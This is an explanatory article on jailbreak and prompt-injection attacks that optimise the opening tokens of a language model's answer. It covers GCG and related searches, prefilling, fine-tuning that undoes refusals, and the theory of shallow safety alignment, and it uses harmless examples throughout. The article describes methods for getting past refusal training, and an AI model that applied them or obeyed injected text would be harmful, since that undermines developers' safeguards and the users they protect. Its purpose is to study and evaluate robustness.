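# Attacks that target only the first tokens of a language model's output

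## How a language model writes, and what an attack on it optimises

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. A chatbot runs such a network in a loop, choosing a piece and adding it to the passage before making the next prediction. Developers train chatbots to decline certain requests, and researchers who test that training have built algorithms that search for *adversarial inputs*, which make a model behave in a way its developer did not intend. Many of these algorithms search only for inputs that make the model begin its answer with a few chosen words, the *target prefix*. Their designers expect the model to carry on from there. The text it writes after the target prefix is the *continuation*.

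An attack works the same way when its target is harmless. Suppose a user asks a chatbot which river runs through Paris. The answer would normally begin with "The Seine", but an attacker wants it to begin with "Good morning!"

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are whole words, while tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In the textbook's example, after the words "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. If the program picks "all" and appends it, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" now has 0.77. A model that predicts each token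 from the input and all the tokens it has already written is *autoregressive*.

The probability of a whole answer follows from these single steps by the chain rule. Write x for the input and y for an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, and so on up to y_T. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y_{<t} stands for the answer's tokens before position t. This is an identity, not an approximation. It also holds for an opening alone, with the product stopping at the opening's last token.

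The answer "Good morning!" can serve as an example, treated as three tokens ("Good", "morning" and "!") with invented probabilities. After the question about Paris, "Good" might have a probability of 0.001. Given "Good", "morning" might have 0.4, and given both, the exclamation mark might have 0.5. The product is 0.0002, or one answer in 5,000. Nearly all of the difficulty is in getting the first token, because a chatbot rarely begins an answer to a question about rivers with "Good", but once it has, "morning" is a likely next token.

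### Writing an answer and scoring one

A program can use these probabilities to write new text or to score existing text. In a lecture at Linköping University, Heintz (2026) treats the two as equivalent views of a language model because of the chain rule. Scoring lets a model rank "I saw a van" above the similar-sounding "eyes awe of an".

To write, the program needs a rule for choosing a token from each distribution. *Greedy decoding* always takes the most probable one, so the same input always yields the same answer. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Most chatbots sample, usually with a setting called temperature. The network first produces a raw score u for each token, and the program divides the scores by the temperature τ before turning them into probabilities:

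$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Lowering the temperature raises the probability of the most likely token. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-token example, that probability is 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. As the temperature nears zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

What counts as a successful attack depends on the decoding rule. Under greedy decoding, the greeting appears only if each of its three tokens is the most probable at its position. A probability above one half for the whole greeting guarantees this, because each token's probability must then also exceed one half. But greedy decoding can also write the greeting at lower probabilities. If each token leads with a probability of only 0.4, the joint probability is 0.064, so greedy decoding writes the greeting every time, while sampling at temperature 1 writes it about once in sixteen tries.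 In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) set the temperature to zero in their experiments. For randomised decoding, they suggest counting an input as a success when the unwanted output has more than some small chance of appearing.

To score a text, the program supplies all of its tokens, and the model computes the probability of each one given the tokens before it. The procedure is the same whether or not the model would have written those tokens itself. It is also used in training, where it is called *teacher forcing*. For the greeting, the program places "Good morning!" after the question and reads off three probabilities, one for each token, even though the model would have started its own answer with "The".

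Scoring a fixed, short opening takes only one run of the network, which is a large practical convenience for an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack aimed at some property of a long answer would first have to generate the answer token by token, then trace the input's effect back through one run per token. Attacks therefore usually minimise the *prefix loss*, the negative logarithm of the target prefix's probability given the input.

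### What each token can read

Tokens influence one another through a mechanism called attention. At each position, the network builds a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Attention computes this list as a weighted sum over positions, with larger weights on those that matter more for that token. In the models discussed here, attention is *causal*, meaning that the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, earlier draft).

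Their example is a sentence about a chicken that did not cross the road "because it was too tired" or "because it was too wide". The last word settles whether "it" means the chicken or the road. A causal model has no access to that word when it processes "it", so its representation of "it" may partly encode both meanings.

Because the answer comes after the question, each token of the answer can draw on the whole input and on all of the answer so far. The answer does not affect the network's representation of the input, so the question about Paris is represented the same way whether the answer opens with the Seine or with a greeting. An attacker's tokens can therefore affect a late word of the answer directly, because that word's position can attend to them, and indirectly, through the earlier words of the answer that they helped produce. How much each route contributes has to be measured.

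### Training to refuse

Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text from the web. At this stage, it continues text whether or not it should. They next train it on examples of instructions with good responses, and then on preferences. Each preference example pairs an instruction with two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and the training makes the chosen one more probable. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a question about how to embezzle money, where the chosen response declines to help and the rejected one begins to explain. Many current models then go through a stage that rewards correct reasoning on problems with checkable answers.

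Refusal training changes the model's next-token probabilities. After training, the model is likely to refuse requests that the developer wants declined, and unlikely to comply. A compliant opening still has some probability, which can be calculated with the chain rule. An attack on refusal training looks for an input that makes this opening likely.

### Who attacks, and what they can see

The attacker may be the user. A chatbot application wraps the user's message in a longer text, with the developer's instructions in front and markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The user controls only the message, so they can't choose the last tokens before the answer. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier work had made the problem easier by letting the attacker write right up to the point where the model starts writing. A user's attempt to get round the developer's restrictions is called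 a *jailbreak*.

The attacker may also be a third party who never talks to the model. An assistant that summarises web pages or sorts email takes in text written by strangers, and some of that text may be there to steer it, which is called *prompt injection*. The taxonomy of attacks published by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes this weakness to models taking in data and instructions through a single channel. In a harmless example, the owner of a web page about Paris hides a passage in it that makes any summary begin with "Good morning!". The victim here is the user. The attacker may have to be stealthy, unlike a user attacking a chatbot in private, because someone may notice a strange passage on a public page.

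Attackers also differ in what they can observe. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access.

An attacker with *white-box* access has the whole network and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to any part of the input would affect the probability of the greeting. Anyone can have this access to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the network's internal numbers, called weights.

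At the next level, the attacker sees the model's output scores but not its internals. The attacker can therefore tell that the greeting's probability has risen from one in 5,000 to one in 500, even though no answer has yet contained it. Nasr and colleagues call this setting "black-box with logits", while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it "gray-box".

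At the last level, the attacker sends an input and sees only the text of the answer. The same tenfold improvement is now very hard to detect, because at a probability of one in 500, a batch of twenty sampled answers has about a 4% chance of containing even one greeting.

These levels describe access to one particular model. An attacker can sometimes get round them by optimising an input on an open-weight model and then trying it on a closed one. If the input also works on the closed model, it is said to *transfer*. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported that inputs found on small open models succeeded in up to 84% of cases against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but in only 2.1% against Claude. These results are for models from 2023, and the gap between them shows that transfer is not guaranteed.

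### The search

The attacker must still find an input that lowers this quantity. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker cannot directly adjust the input in small, smooth steps, as attacks on images do. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues found that the best search method of the day succeeded in only 8% of cases on Vicuna, a chatbot trained to avoid toxic output. They did not conclude that the model was safe, because the searches also failed in tests where they had made sure that a working input existed.

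A month later, Zou and colleagues changed this with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG attaches a string of filler tokens to the request and changes only those tokens. For each position in the string, it uses gradients to roughly estimate which replacement tokens would lower the loss most. These estimates take little compute but are unreliable, because they treat replacing a token as if it were a small change, so GCG uses them only to make a shortlist. It then picks a random selection of swaps from the shortlist, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, makes the best swap, and starts again from the new string. After many rounds, this usually produces a string that looks like gibberish and makes the target prefix probable.

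GCG works the same way whatever the loss measures. Its target could be a greeting, a refusal or a wrong answer to the question about Paris, and other search methods could also be used to target the greeting. The objective and the search method are separate choices, but reports of an attack's success or failure often don't distinguish between them.

Zou and colleagues' own comparison shows how much the search method alone can matter. When the task was to make Vicuna produce an exact given string, GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings, an older method called AutoPrompt for 25%, and two other methods for none. AutoPrompt differs from GCG in a seemingly small way. It chooses one position in advance and considers swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions.

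Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran a broader test in *TROPT*, a software framework that lets the model, loss, search method and input be changed independently. They ran 14 search methods on four open-weight models, with the same loss on a target prefix and the same cap on computation, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss each one reached. GCG had an average rank of about 4.5, and a variant called PAL did best, at about 3. RAL, which is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, averaged about 5. PAL's lead over RAL is larger than chance would explain, so the gradient does help. But RAL performed about as well as GCG by simply trying token swaps and keeping the good ones, which requires only output scores, so withholding gradients protects a model less than it might seem to.

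An attacker can also search without using an algorithm of this family. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. They used another language model to propose and revise inputs, trained a model by trial and error to write them, and ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried by hand. By choosing a method to suit each defence, they broke 12 published defences, most of them in over 90% of attempts, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A defence that withstands GCG has therefore withstood only one kind of search, run for a limited time, and a better search may still achieve the same objective.

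## The loss on a target prefix

Since 2023, these searches have usually minimized the prefix loss. Two papers established this approach. In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues used the loss to avoid testing whole outputs, and in July, Zou and colleagues gave it the form that most later attacks have copied.

### From whole outputs to openings

Earlier searches mostly aimed at complete texts. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a few words that would make GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text whatever the user wrote next. A good language model continues the text it is given, so no single sentence could follow every input. They therefore aimed for output similar in content to a set of target sentences. Their loss summed a term for every token of every target sentence, and thirty short sentences they wrote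 themselves were enough.

One task in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) had a stricter goal, which was to make greedy decoding produce one exact output, such as the name of a US senator. Most small changes to the input don't affect whether the output matches, so a search that checks only for a match can't measure its progress. Jones and colleagues therefore maximised the output's log-probability, which changes slightly with each token swapped in the input.

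Carlini and colleagues wanted to know whether a chatbot's answer contained toxic language anywhere. Many different answers would qualify, so there was no exact output to score. They instead required the first j tokens of the answer to equal a chosen string, with j much smaller than the length of the answer. A single run of the network was then enough to score it. In their experiments on text, the string was one to three tokens long.

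This shortcut relies on the rest of the answer being consistent with the opening. Carlini and colleagues found that it generally was, with exceptions. In one, Vicuna's output began with the rude phrase the attack called for, followed by a claim to be only joking and a polite offer to help. Their automatic test counted this as a success because it checked for toxic words anywhere in the answer.

### An opening that agrees to the request

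Zou and colleagues wanted the model to carry out a request it would normally refuse, rather than output a rude phrase. A harmless example is a cooking chatbot whose developer has trained it to decline everything unrelated to food. If a user asks it for a limerick about the Seine, a refusal would probably start with an apology, while a compliant answer might start with "Here is a limerick about the Seine". Zou and colleagues chose target prefixes of the second kind, which signal agreement and repeat the request.

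The idea came from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes messages that instruct the model to begin with a certain innocuous phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model tends to follow it. A refusal would then be out of place, because refusals rarely follow such phrases in the model's pretraining text.

Asking the model in words to begin with the target prefix did not work very well. When Zou and colleagues added such an instruction to their test requests, the success rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. It stayed at zero on two versions of Claude. The better of two suffixes they optimised on Vicuna models reached about 34% on both GPT models.

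Zou and colleagues considered and rejected two other targets, one of which was a complete answer. There are countless possible limericks about the Seine, and a search that targeted one of them would have to make the model write that poem when it might much more readily write another. A complete answer also fits only one request, while they wanted a single suffix that would work on many. An agreeing opening is easy to adapt because only the restated request changes. To find these universal suffixes, they used 25 requests, gave each its own opening, and added up the losses.

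The other candidate was the first token alone. Carlini and colleagues had found that this was often enough for models that also read images, where the attacker can adjust every pixel. With text, Zou and colleagues saw a risk that the suffix would override the request. For instance, the suffix might come to mean that the user would rather hear a joke, and the chatbot would start with the agreeable word in the target and then tell the joke. Restating the request in the target makes this less likely, because a model that is about to tell a joke is unlikely to announce a limerick about the Seine. Zou and colleagues report that this longer target worked best.

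GCG's best-known results come from two separate tasks. In the request task, GCG got Vicuna to make a reasonable attempt at 99 of 100 requests that it should have refused. In the exact-string task, GCG got Vicuna to output the target string 88% of the time. The strings averaged 16 tokens, and the loss covered the whole string, so success didn't depend on what Vicuna wrote afterwards. In the request task, the loss covered only the opening of the response, so the 99 successes mean that Vicuna nearly always continued as the attackers hoped. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had more thorough safety training, GCG succeeded on 56% of requests and 57% of strings.

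Later figures are mostly much lower. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG with the same kind of target and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The success rate was 62.6% on the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B, 39.9% on LLaMA-3.2-1B and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. They attribute the decline to model size, but the three models come from three developers with different training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

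A low success rate does not always mean that models have improved. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran GCG on the same Llama-2 model as Zou and colleagues, and a human annotator judged only 4.2% of the answers successful. The model had not changed in the three years since its release. Stricter judging explains little of the gap between the two studies, because eight automatic evaluators gave rates between 3.5% and 6.7%. The more likely cause is that the 2026 study used much less computation for the search.

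### The formula

Let x be the whole input, including the attacker's tokens, and let y* be a target prefix of k tokens. The prefix loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(y^*_{1:k} \mid x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p(y^*_i \mid x, y^*_{<i})$$

The attacker minimises the loss by changing only their own tokens within x. The natural logarithm turns the product from the chain rule into a sum with one term per token. The minus sign makes every term zero or positive, and the loss is zero only if the model assigns the prefix a probability of 1.

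For the greeting "Good morning!", with the invented probabilities 0.001, 0.4 and 0.5, the three terms are 6.91, 0.92 and 0.69. They add up to 8.52, which corresponds to the joint probability of 0.0002. Whenever the loss falls by 2.3, the greeting becomes ten times as likely. Once the loss is below 0.69, the greeting's probability is above one half, and greedy decoding is certain to write it.

Recent work still uses the same formula. Akar (2026) describes it in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* as the model's "surprise" at the target tokens. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines GCG's objective in the same way.

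The logarithm also means that a given increase in probability lowers the loss most for the least likely token, which is often the first. Raising a token's probability from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising another's from 0.95 to 0.97 lowers it by only 0.02. The formula in Wallace and colleagues' paper has the opposite effect because it minimises the sum of log(1 − p). The first of these changes would lower that sum by only 0.02, and the second by 0.51.

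Summing losses over several requests has a similar effect. Suppose one suffix gives the target openings for two requests probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, and another suffix gives each opening a probability of 0.1. The summed losses are 7.0 and 4.6, so the search picks the second suffix. Yet under greedy decoding, the first suffix is sure to produce the opening with probability 0.9, while the second may well produce neither.

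### Harmless continuations count too

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) writes the attacker's real goal as a yes-or-no condition: find a suffix for which a judge, shown the model's answer, returns 1. The prefix loss replaces this condition with the probability that the answer's first tokens match the target.

To see what the replacement changes, consider every answer that begins with the target prefix. Each consists of the prefix and some continuation c, which may be empty. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, point out that the probability of the prefix is the sum of the probabilities of all these answers:

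$$p(y^*_{1:k} \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(y^*_{1:k}\, c \mid x)$$

This follows from the chain rule. Each term on the right is the probability of the prefix times the probability of c given the prefix. After the prefix, the model must either stop or produce more text, so the conditional probabilities add up to 1.

The probability of the prefix is a sum over all continuations, including those of no use to the attacker. The cooking chatbot might announce a limerick about the Seine and then write it, or announce one and then say that it can only help with recipes. Both answers count towards the probability of the prefix, and the prefix loss does not distinguish between them. A search that minimises this loss may therefore find a suffix that makes the announcement very likely but the limerick no more likely than before.

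Zhu and colleagues compare this with an ideal objective, which they call the oracle objective. If S is the set of all answers that a judge would accept, the ideal loss is

$$-\log \sum_{y \in S} p(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this in practice, because S contains far too many answers. The two sums share only some of their answers. The target opening followed by a limerick counts towards both, while the target opening followed by a refusal counts only towards the prefix loss. An answer that skips the opening and starts with the first line of the limerick counts only towards the ideal loss.

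### When the total hides the first token

The prefix loss can mislead in two ways, and the first concerns the opening itself. For example, the tokens of a four-token target might have probabilities of 0.02, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 with input A, and 0.367 each with input B.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with input A | 3.91 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 4.01 |
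| Loss with input B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.01 |

The totals are nearly equal, and a model sampling at temperature 1 would write the prefix about once in 55 tries with either input. Under greedy decoding, the two inputs give very different results. With input B, the model writes the whole prefix as long as no other token has a probability above 0.367 at any of the four positions. With input A, the model gets the first token wrong if any other token has a probability above 0.02 at that position. In a chatbot that tends to refuse, some other token almost always does, such as the first word of an apology.

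The high probabilities of the other three tokens are then irrelevant. They come from teacher forcing, so they describe how the model would continue after an opening it does not write.

A longer target makes the problem harder to spot, particularly if a program reports the average loss per token. Suppose the first token of a 20-token target has a probability of 0.02 and the rest are almost certain. The average loss is about 0.2, which makes the attack look nearly finished.

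Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They took inputs from a GCG run that had a low loss but still failed, and at each position they ranked the target token against all the other tokens the model could have written. The target tokens ranked at or near the top everywhere except at the first position, where a token that begins a refusal ranked higher. Once the model had written that token, it continued the refusal.

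Liao and Sun connect this to *exposure bias*, a known weakness of teacher forcing that arises because the model has to continue from its own tokens in use. They gave the first few tokens more weight in the loss, but this did not eliminate the failures. Inputs with a lower loss were more likely to succeed, but many with a higher loss also succeeded, so choosing the input with the lowest loss was not a reliable way to find one that worked.

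Greedy decoding can also produce the exact target output when that output's probability is far below one half, as Jones and colleagues often saw.

### When the opening appears and the answer still fails

The second way concerns what comes after the opening. Any successful answer either begins with the target prefix or does not, so for a given input

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{prefix})\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{prefix}) + P(\text{no prefix})\,P(\text{success} \mid \text{no prefix})$$

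Suppose an attacker has found a suffix with which the cooking chatbot announces a limerick 90% of the time. After the announcement, it writes one in only 10% of cases and otherwise says that it can only discuss food. Without the announcement, it never writes one. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.09$$

The attack succeeds 9% of the time. The loss on the target prefix is only 0.11, so by that measure the search is almost done. Even if the search continued until the model was certain to produce the prefix, the success rate would rise only to 10%.

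A different suffix might produce the announcement only 30% of the time but get a limerick after 60% of those announcements. If the last term is again zero, this suffix succeeds 18% of the time, twice as often as the first. But its prefix loss is higher, at 1.20, so a search that compared the two losses would discard it.

The last term can also be above zero. If the chatbot given the first suffix wrote a limerick in half of the cases where it skipped the announcement, the success rate would rise from 9% to 14%, but the prefix loss would not change.

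All of these probabilities depend on the input, so each swap can change both the chance of the prefix and the chance of success after it. The loss measures only the chance of the prefix. Lowering the loss would always raise the success rate if the chance of success after the prefix were the same for every input and answers with other openings never succeeded. How closely real models meet these conditions has to be tested.

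A model that starts with the target prefix does not always go on to give a harmful answer. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, show an attack on Gemma 1.1 7B in which GCG made the target prefix more than 60% likely. The model then completed its answer harmlessly, in a way they describe as almost mocking the attacker. They call the objective inconsistent, because improving it does not necessarily make the attack more successful. Even a search that minimized the loss perfectly could produce a failed attack, so a low success rate may reflect a poor objective rather than a robust model.

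Zhu and colleagues observed the same thing on a larger scale. They collected 800 answers from GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled them by hand, counting an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, realistic and kept to the request. About 90% of the attacks on each model failed. Llama-2 often refused outright, while Gemma-2 rarely refused and instead gave incomplete or irrelevant answers. In one example, the answer opens by agreeing to a violent request and then gives advice on planting seeds. Wan and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the model agrees to a dangerous request but gives a recipe for a sauce.

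When Zhu and colleagues sorted the attacks by final loss, those with a lower loss led to fewer outright refusals. But the other kinds of failure became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%. They also skipped the search by writing the target prefix into the answer themselves and letting the model continue, a technique known as *prefilling*. This has the same effect as a prefix loss of zero. The outright refusals disappeared, but incomplete and off-target answers remained frequent, and the success rate was not much higher than with GCG.

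## Why later tokens tend to follow the first ones

An attacker who forces a target prefix relies on the model to write the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that the model often does so because refusal training mostly changes the next-token probabilities at the first few positions of an answer, by just enough to produce a refusal there. The paper calls this *shallow alignment*. Its experiments used Llama-2 and the first Gemma models, which are now several generations old, so its numbers are out of date, but later researchers still use its definition and test designs.

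An extreme case makes the idea precise. Let h be an answer in which the cooking chatbot announces a limerick and then writes it, and let h₁ be its first token. By the chain rule,

$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training could lower the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The chatbot would then never write the limerick by itself, and a developer who tested it with ordinary requests would see no failures. But if anything else supplied the first token, the chatbot would write the rest of the limerick.

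### The 2024 experiments

Qi and colleagues first asked whether a refusing opening is enough to make a model safe. They gave 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark to *base models*, which have had no training to refuse, and had GPT-4 judge the answers. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. The researchers then prefilled the answers with short refusals. With the most effective opening, which both apologised and declined, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. A bare apology lowered both rates only to about 14%.

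The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining rarely go on to help. Refusal training can therefore take a shortcut by making the opening of a refusal likely and relying on the base model's existing tendency to continue it. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the version trained to refuse, began 96.1% of its answers to these requests with one of two stock phrases.

To check whether training had taken the shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared trained and base models position by position. Their measure was the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart:

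$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

P is the trained model's probability for each possible next token v, and Q is the base model's. Suppose the cooking chatbot can begin a reply only with "Here" or "Sorry". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and training changes these to 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence at the first position is then about 0.81. If both models give the same probabilities for the next token after "Here", the divergence at the second position is zero.

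For the comparison, Qi and colleagues collected a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. They fed each answer to both models by teacher forcing and averaged the divergence at each position. For Llama and Gemma alike, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones. A divergence of 0.5 is still sizeable. Raising one of two equally likely tokens to a probability of 95% produces a divergence of that size.

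The divergence also includes every other kind of difference, such as style. Bach and colleagues looked at which tokens the base model favoured more than the trained one did, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. The number of such tokens fell from 45 at the first positions to 35 later in harmful contexts, and from 30 to 25 in harmless ones. Some of the decline is therefore unrelated to refusing.

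In the third experiment, Qi and colleagues tested behaviour directly by prefilling the first k tokens of each harmful answer and letting Llama-2-7B-Chat continue. Without prefilling, the model almost never gave a harmful answer.

| Prefilled tokens | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |

Five tokens account for most of the effect, which fits shallow alignment. But the rate levels off far below the 100% expected in the extreme case, so this model often did not produce a harmful answer even when given the first 40 tokens of one. The content of the opening probably matters too. These openings came from real harmful answers, whereas Zhu and colleagues prefilled only an announcement. They also applied a stricter standard of success, and found that most attacks still failed.

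Further evidence comes from undoing the refusal training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss and its gradients were largest at the first tokens, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. In a separate test, they penalised changes at the first five positions much more heavily than changes elsewhere. The same kind of training then left the harmful rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. Because this test was an intervention, it supports the claim that much of the model's refusal behaviour depended on the first tokens more strongly than the divergence curves do.

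### Openings that training rarely visits

Qi and colleagues suggested that safety training stays shallow because of the text it uses. People who write example answers for training don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model itself writes, the model also gets little practice at recovering from a harmful opening, because it hardly ever writes one once it has learned to open with a refusal.

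Preference data may add to the problem. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by Qi, Qiu and colleagues, reports that the differences between preferred and rejected responses are often concentrated in the early tokens. If so, a model can fit the data by learning how good answers begin.

A small calculation shows how reinforcement learning could produce a shallow model. Let q be the probability that the cooking chatbot announces a limerick, and r the probability that it writes one after announcing it. Training tries to lower the product qr. If each probability depends on its own raw score, the product changes with the two scores at these rates:

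$$\text{first choice: } r\,q(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{second choice: } q\,r(1-r)$$

The second rate divided by the first is (1 − r)/(1 − q). Suppose q starts at 0.6 and r at 0.95. The ratio is then one eighth, so training moves the first choice's score eight times as fast as the second's. When q has dropped to 0.01, r is still about 0.93. The chatbot now writes a limerick in about 0.9% of its answers, but if someone else supplies the announcement, it writes one 93% of the time.

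If r starts at 0.57 instead, both choices move at about the same speed, and r ends up below 0.01. Whether training is shallow in this example therefore depends on how likely the base model is to write a limerick once it has announced one. Both rates also contain the factor q, so learning slows for both choices as announcements become rare, and r stays roughly the same. This is the lack of practice that Qi and colleagues described.

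### The argument from when harm is settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, generalises the role of r to answers of any length. Each complete answer has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training minimises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

where λ sets how much harm counts and the second term penalises moving away from the base model. Let h_t be the harm to expect after the first t tokens, averaged over everything the model might write next. Young proves that the gradient of expected harm splits into one term per position:

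$$\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance measures whether a given change in the weights would raise the probability of tokens that lead to more harm. If every token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero. Young uses the term *harm horizon* for the point at which the tokens so far have determined the harm score. Positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient.

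A similar result holds when the early tokens nearly determine how harmful the output is. Let I_t be the average squared change in expected harm when token t arrives. These quantities sum to the total variance of harm, so each I_t measures how much of that variance comes from position t. The gradient from position t is at most proportional to the square root of I_t, and when λ is small, the KL divergence at that position is at most proportional to I_t. If the early tokens determine most of the outcome, this would explain the curves that Qi and colleagues measured.

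Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to the usual objective, and that better optimisation or more data would not change this. The theorem is sound, but the conclusion depends on early tokens fully determining whether the output is harmful. They did not in Llama-2-7B-Chat, where harmful and harmless outcomes were still nearly equally likely after 40 harmful tokens.

For a model that can represent any distribution, the exact minimum of this objective comes from multiplying the base model's probability of each complete answer by e^(−λ·Harm), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If harm is either 0 or 1, this lowers the odds of a harmful outcome by the same factor after any opening that leaves both outcomes possible, however long, so the optimum's protection is not limited to the first tokens.

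In the limerick example with λ = 5, the optimum cuts the overall rate from 57% to about 0.9%, and the rate after an announcement from 95% to about 11%. Gradient training also reached an overall rate of about 0.9%, but left the rate after an announcement at 93%. Training reaches the shallow model first. Young's result is therefore more convincing as an account of slow learning at late positions than as proof that the objective rules out deep alignment.

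Young also notes that all positions in a real model share the same weights, so training aimed at the first tokens can change later ones by accident. According to the theory, such changes beyond the horizon are unrelated to harm. Late in a harmful answer, the trained model should therefore differ from its base model but be no more likely to switch to a refusal.

An experiment by Bach and colleagues bears on this prediction. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model did, which exaggerated the remaining differences between the two. After a four-token harmful opening, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. Exaggerating the differences should not have helped so much if they had been unrelated to harm. The trained model apparently still favoured safe answers after the fourth token, but too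 weakly to change most answers. But the opening was only four tokens long, so Young's prediction could still hold further into an answer.

### The argument from predictable text

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) base their argument on how predictable text becomes once it has begun. They assume that for any small number ε, there is a position after which the base model gives every next token of a training answer a probability above 1 − ε. They call this *autoregressive consistency* and assume it holds for both refusals and harmful answers. Their argument has four steps.

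First, a model's probabilities barely respond to its raw scores when one token is almost certain. With two possible tokens, the rate of response is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. For a full vocabulary, Lyu and colleagues collect these rates in a matrix A and show that its size satisfies

$$\|A\|_F < \sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The next assumption is that the raw scores change with the model's weights at a rate of at most C. A small change in the weights can then change late probabilities at a rate of at most C√(2ε).

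The third step considers the losses of two training methods: supervised training on refusals, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. The gradient of each loss is a sum over token positions. Each term for a late position is at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε), up to a constant factor, so the early terms dominate when ε is small.

Finally, the paper extends the result from one training step to many. The first step hardly changes the late probabilities, so those tokens remain almost certain and the next step hardly changes them either. The bound loosens a little with each step. If the learning rate is small enough, the late probabilities stay within a chosen distance of the base model's throughout training, which is the paper's definition of shallow.

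The proof is valid, but real models don't meet its starting assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and harmful answers. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions and then settled at around 0.5. The researchers say this is high for ordinary language and supports a "soft" version of their assumption. But with ε at 0.5, the bound on A is 1, and A is always below 1, so the theorem rules nothing out. In the two-token case, probabilities respond most strongly at 0.5.

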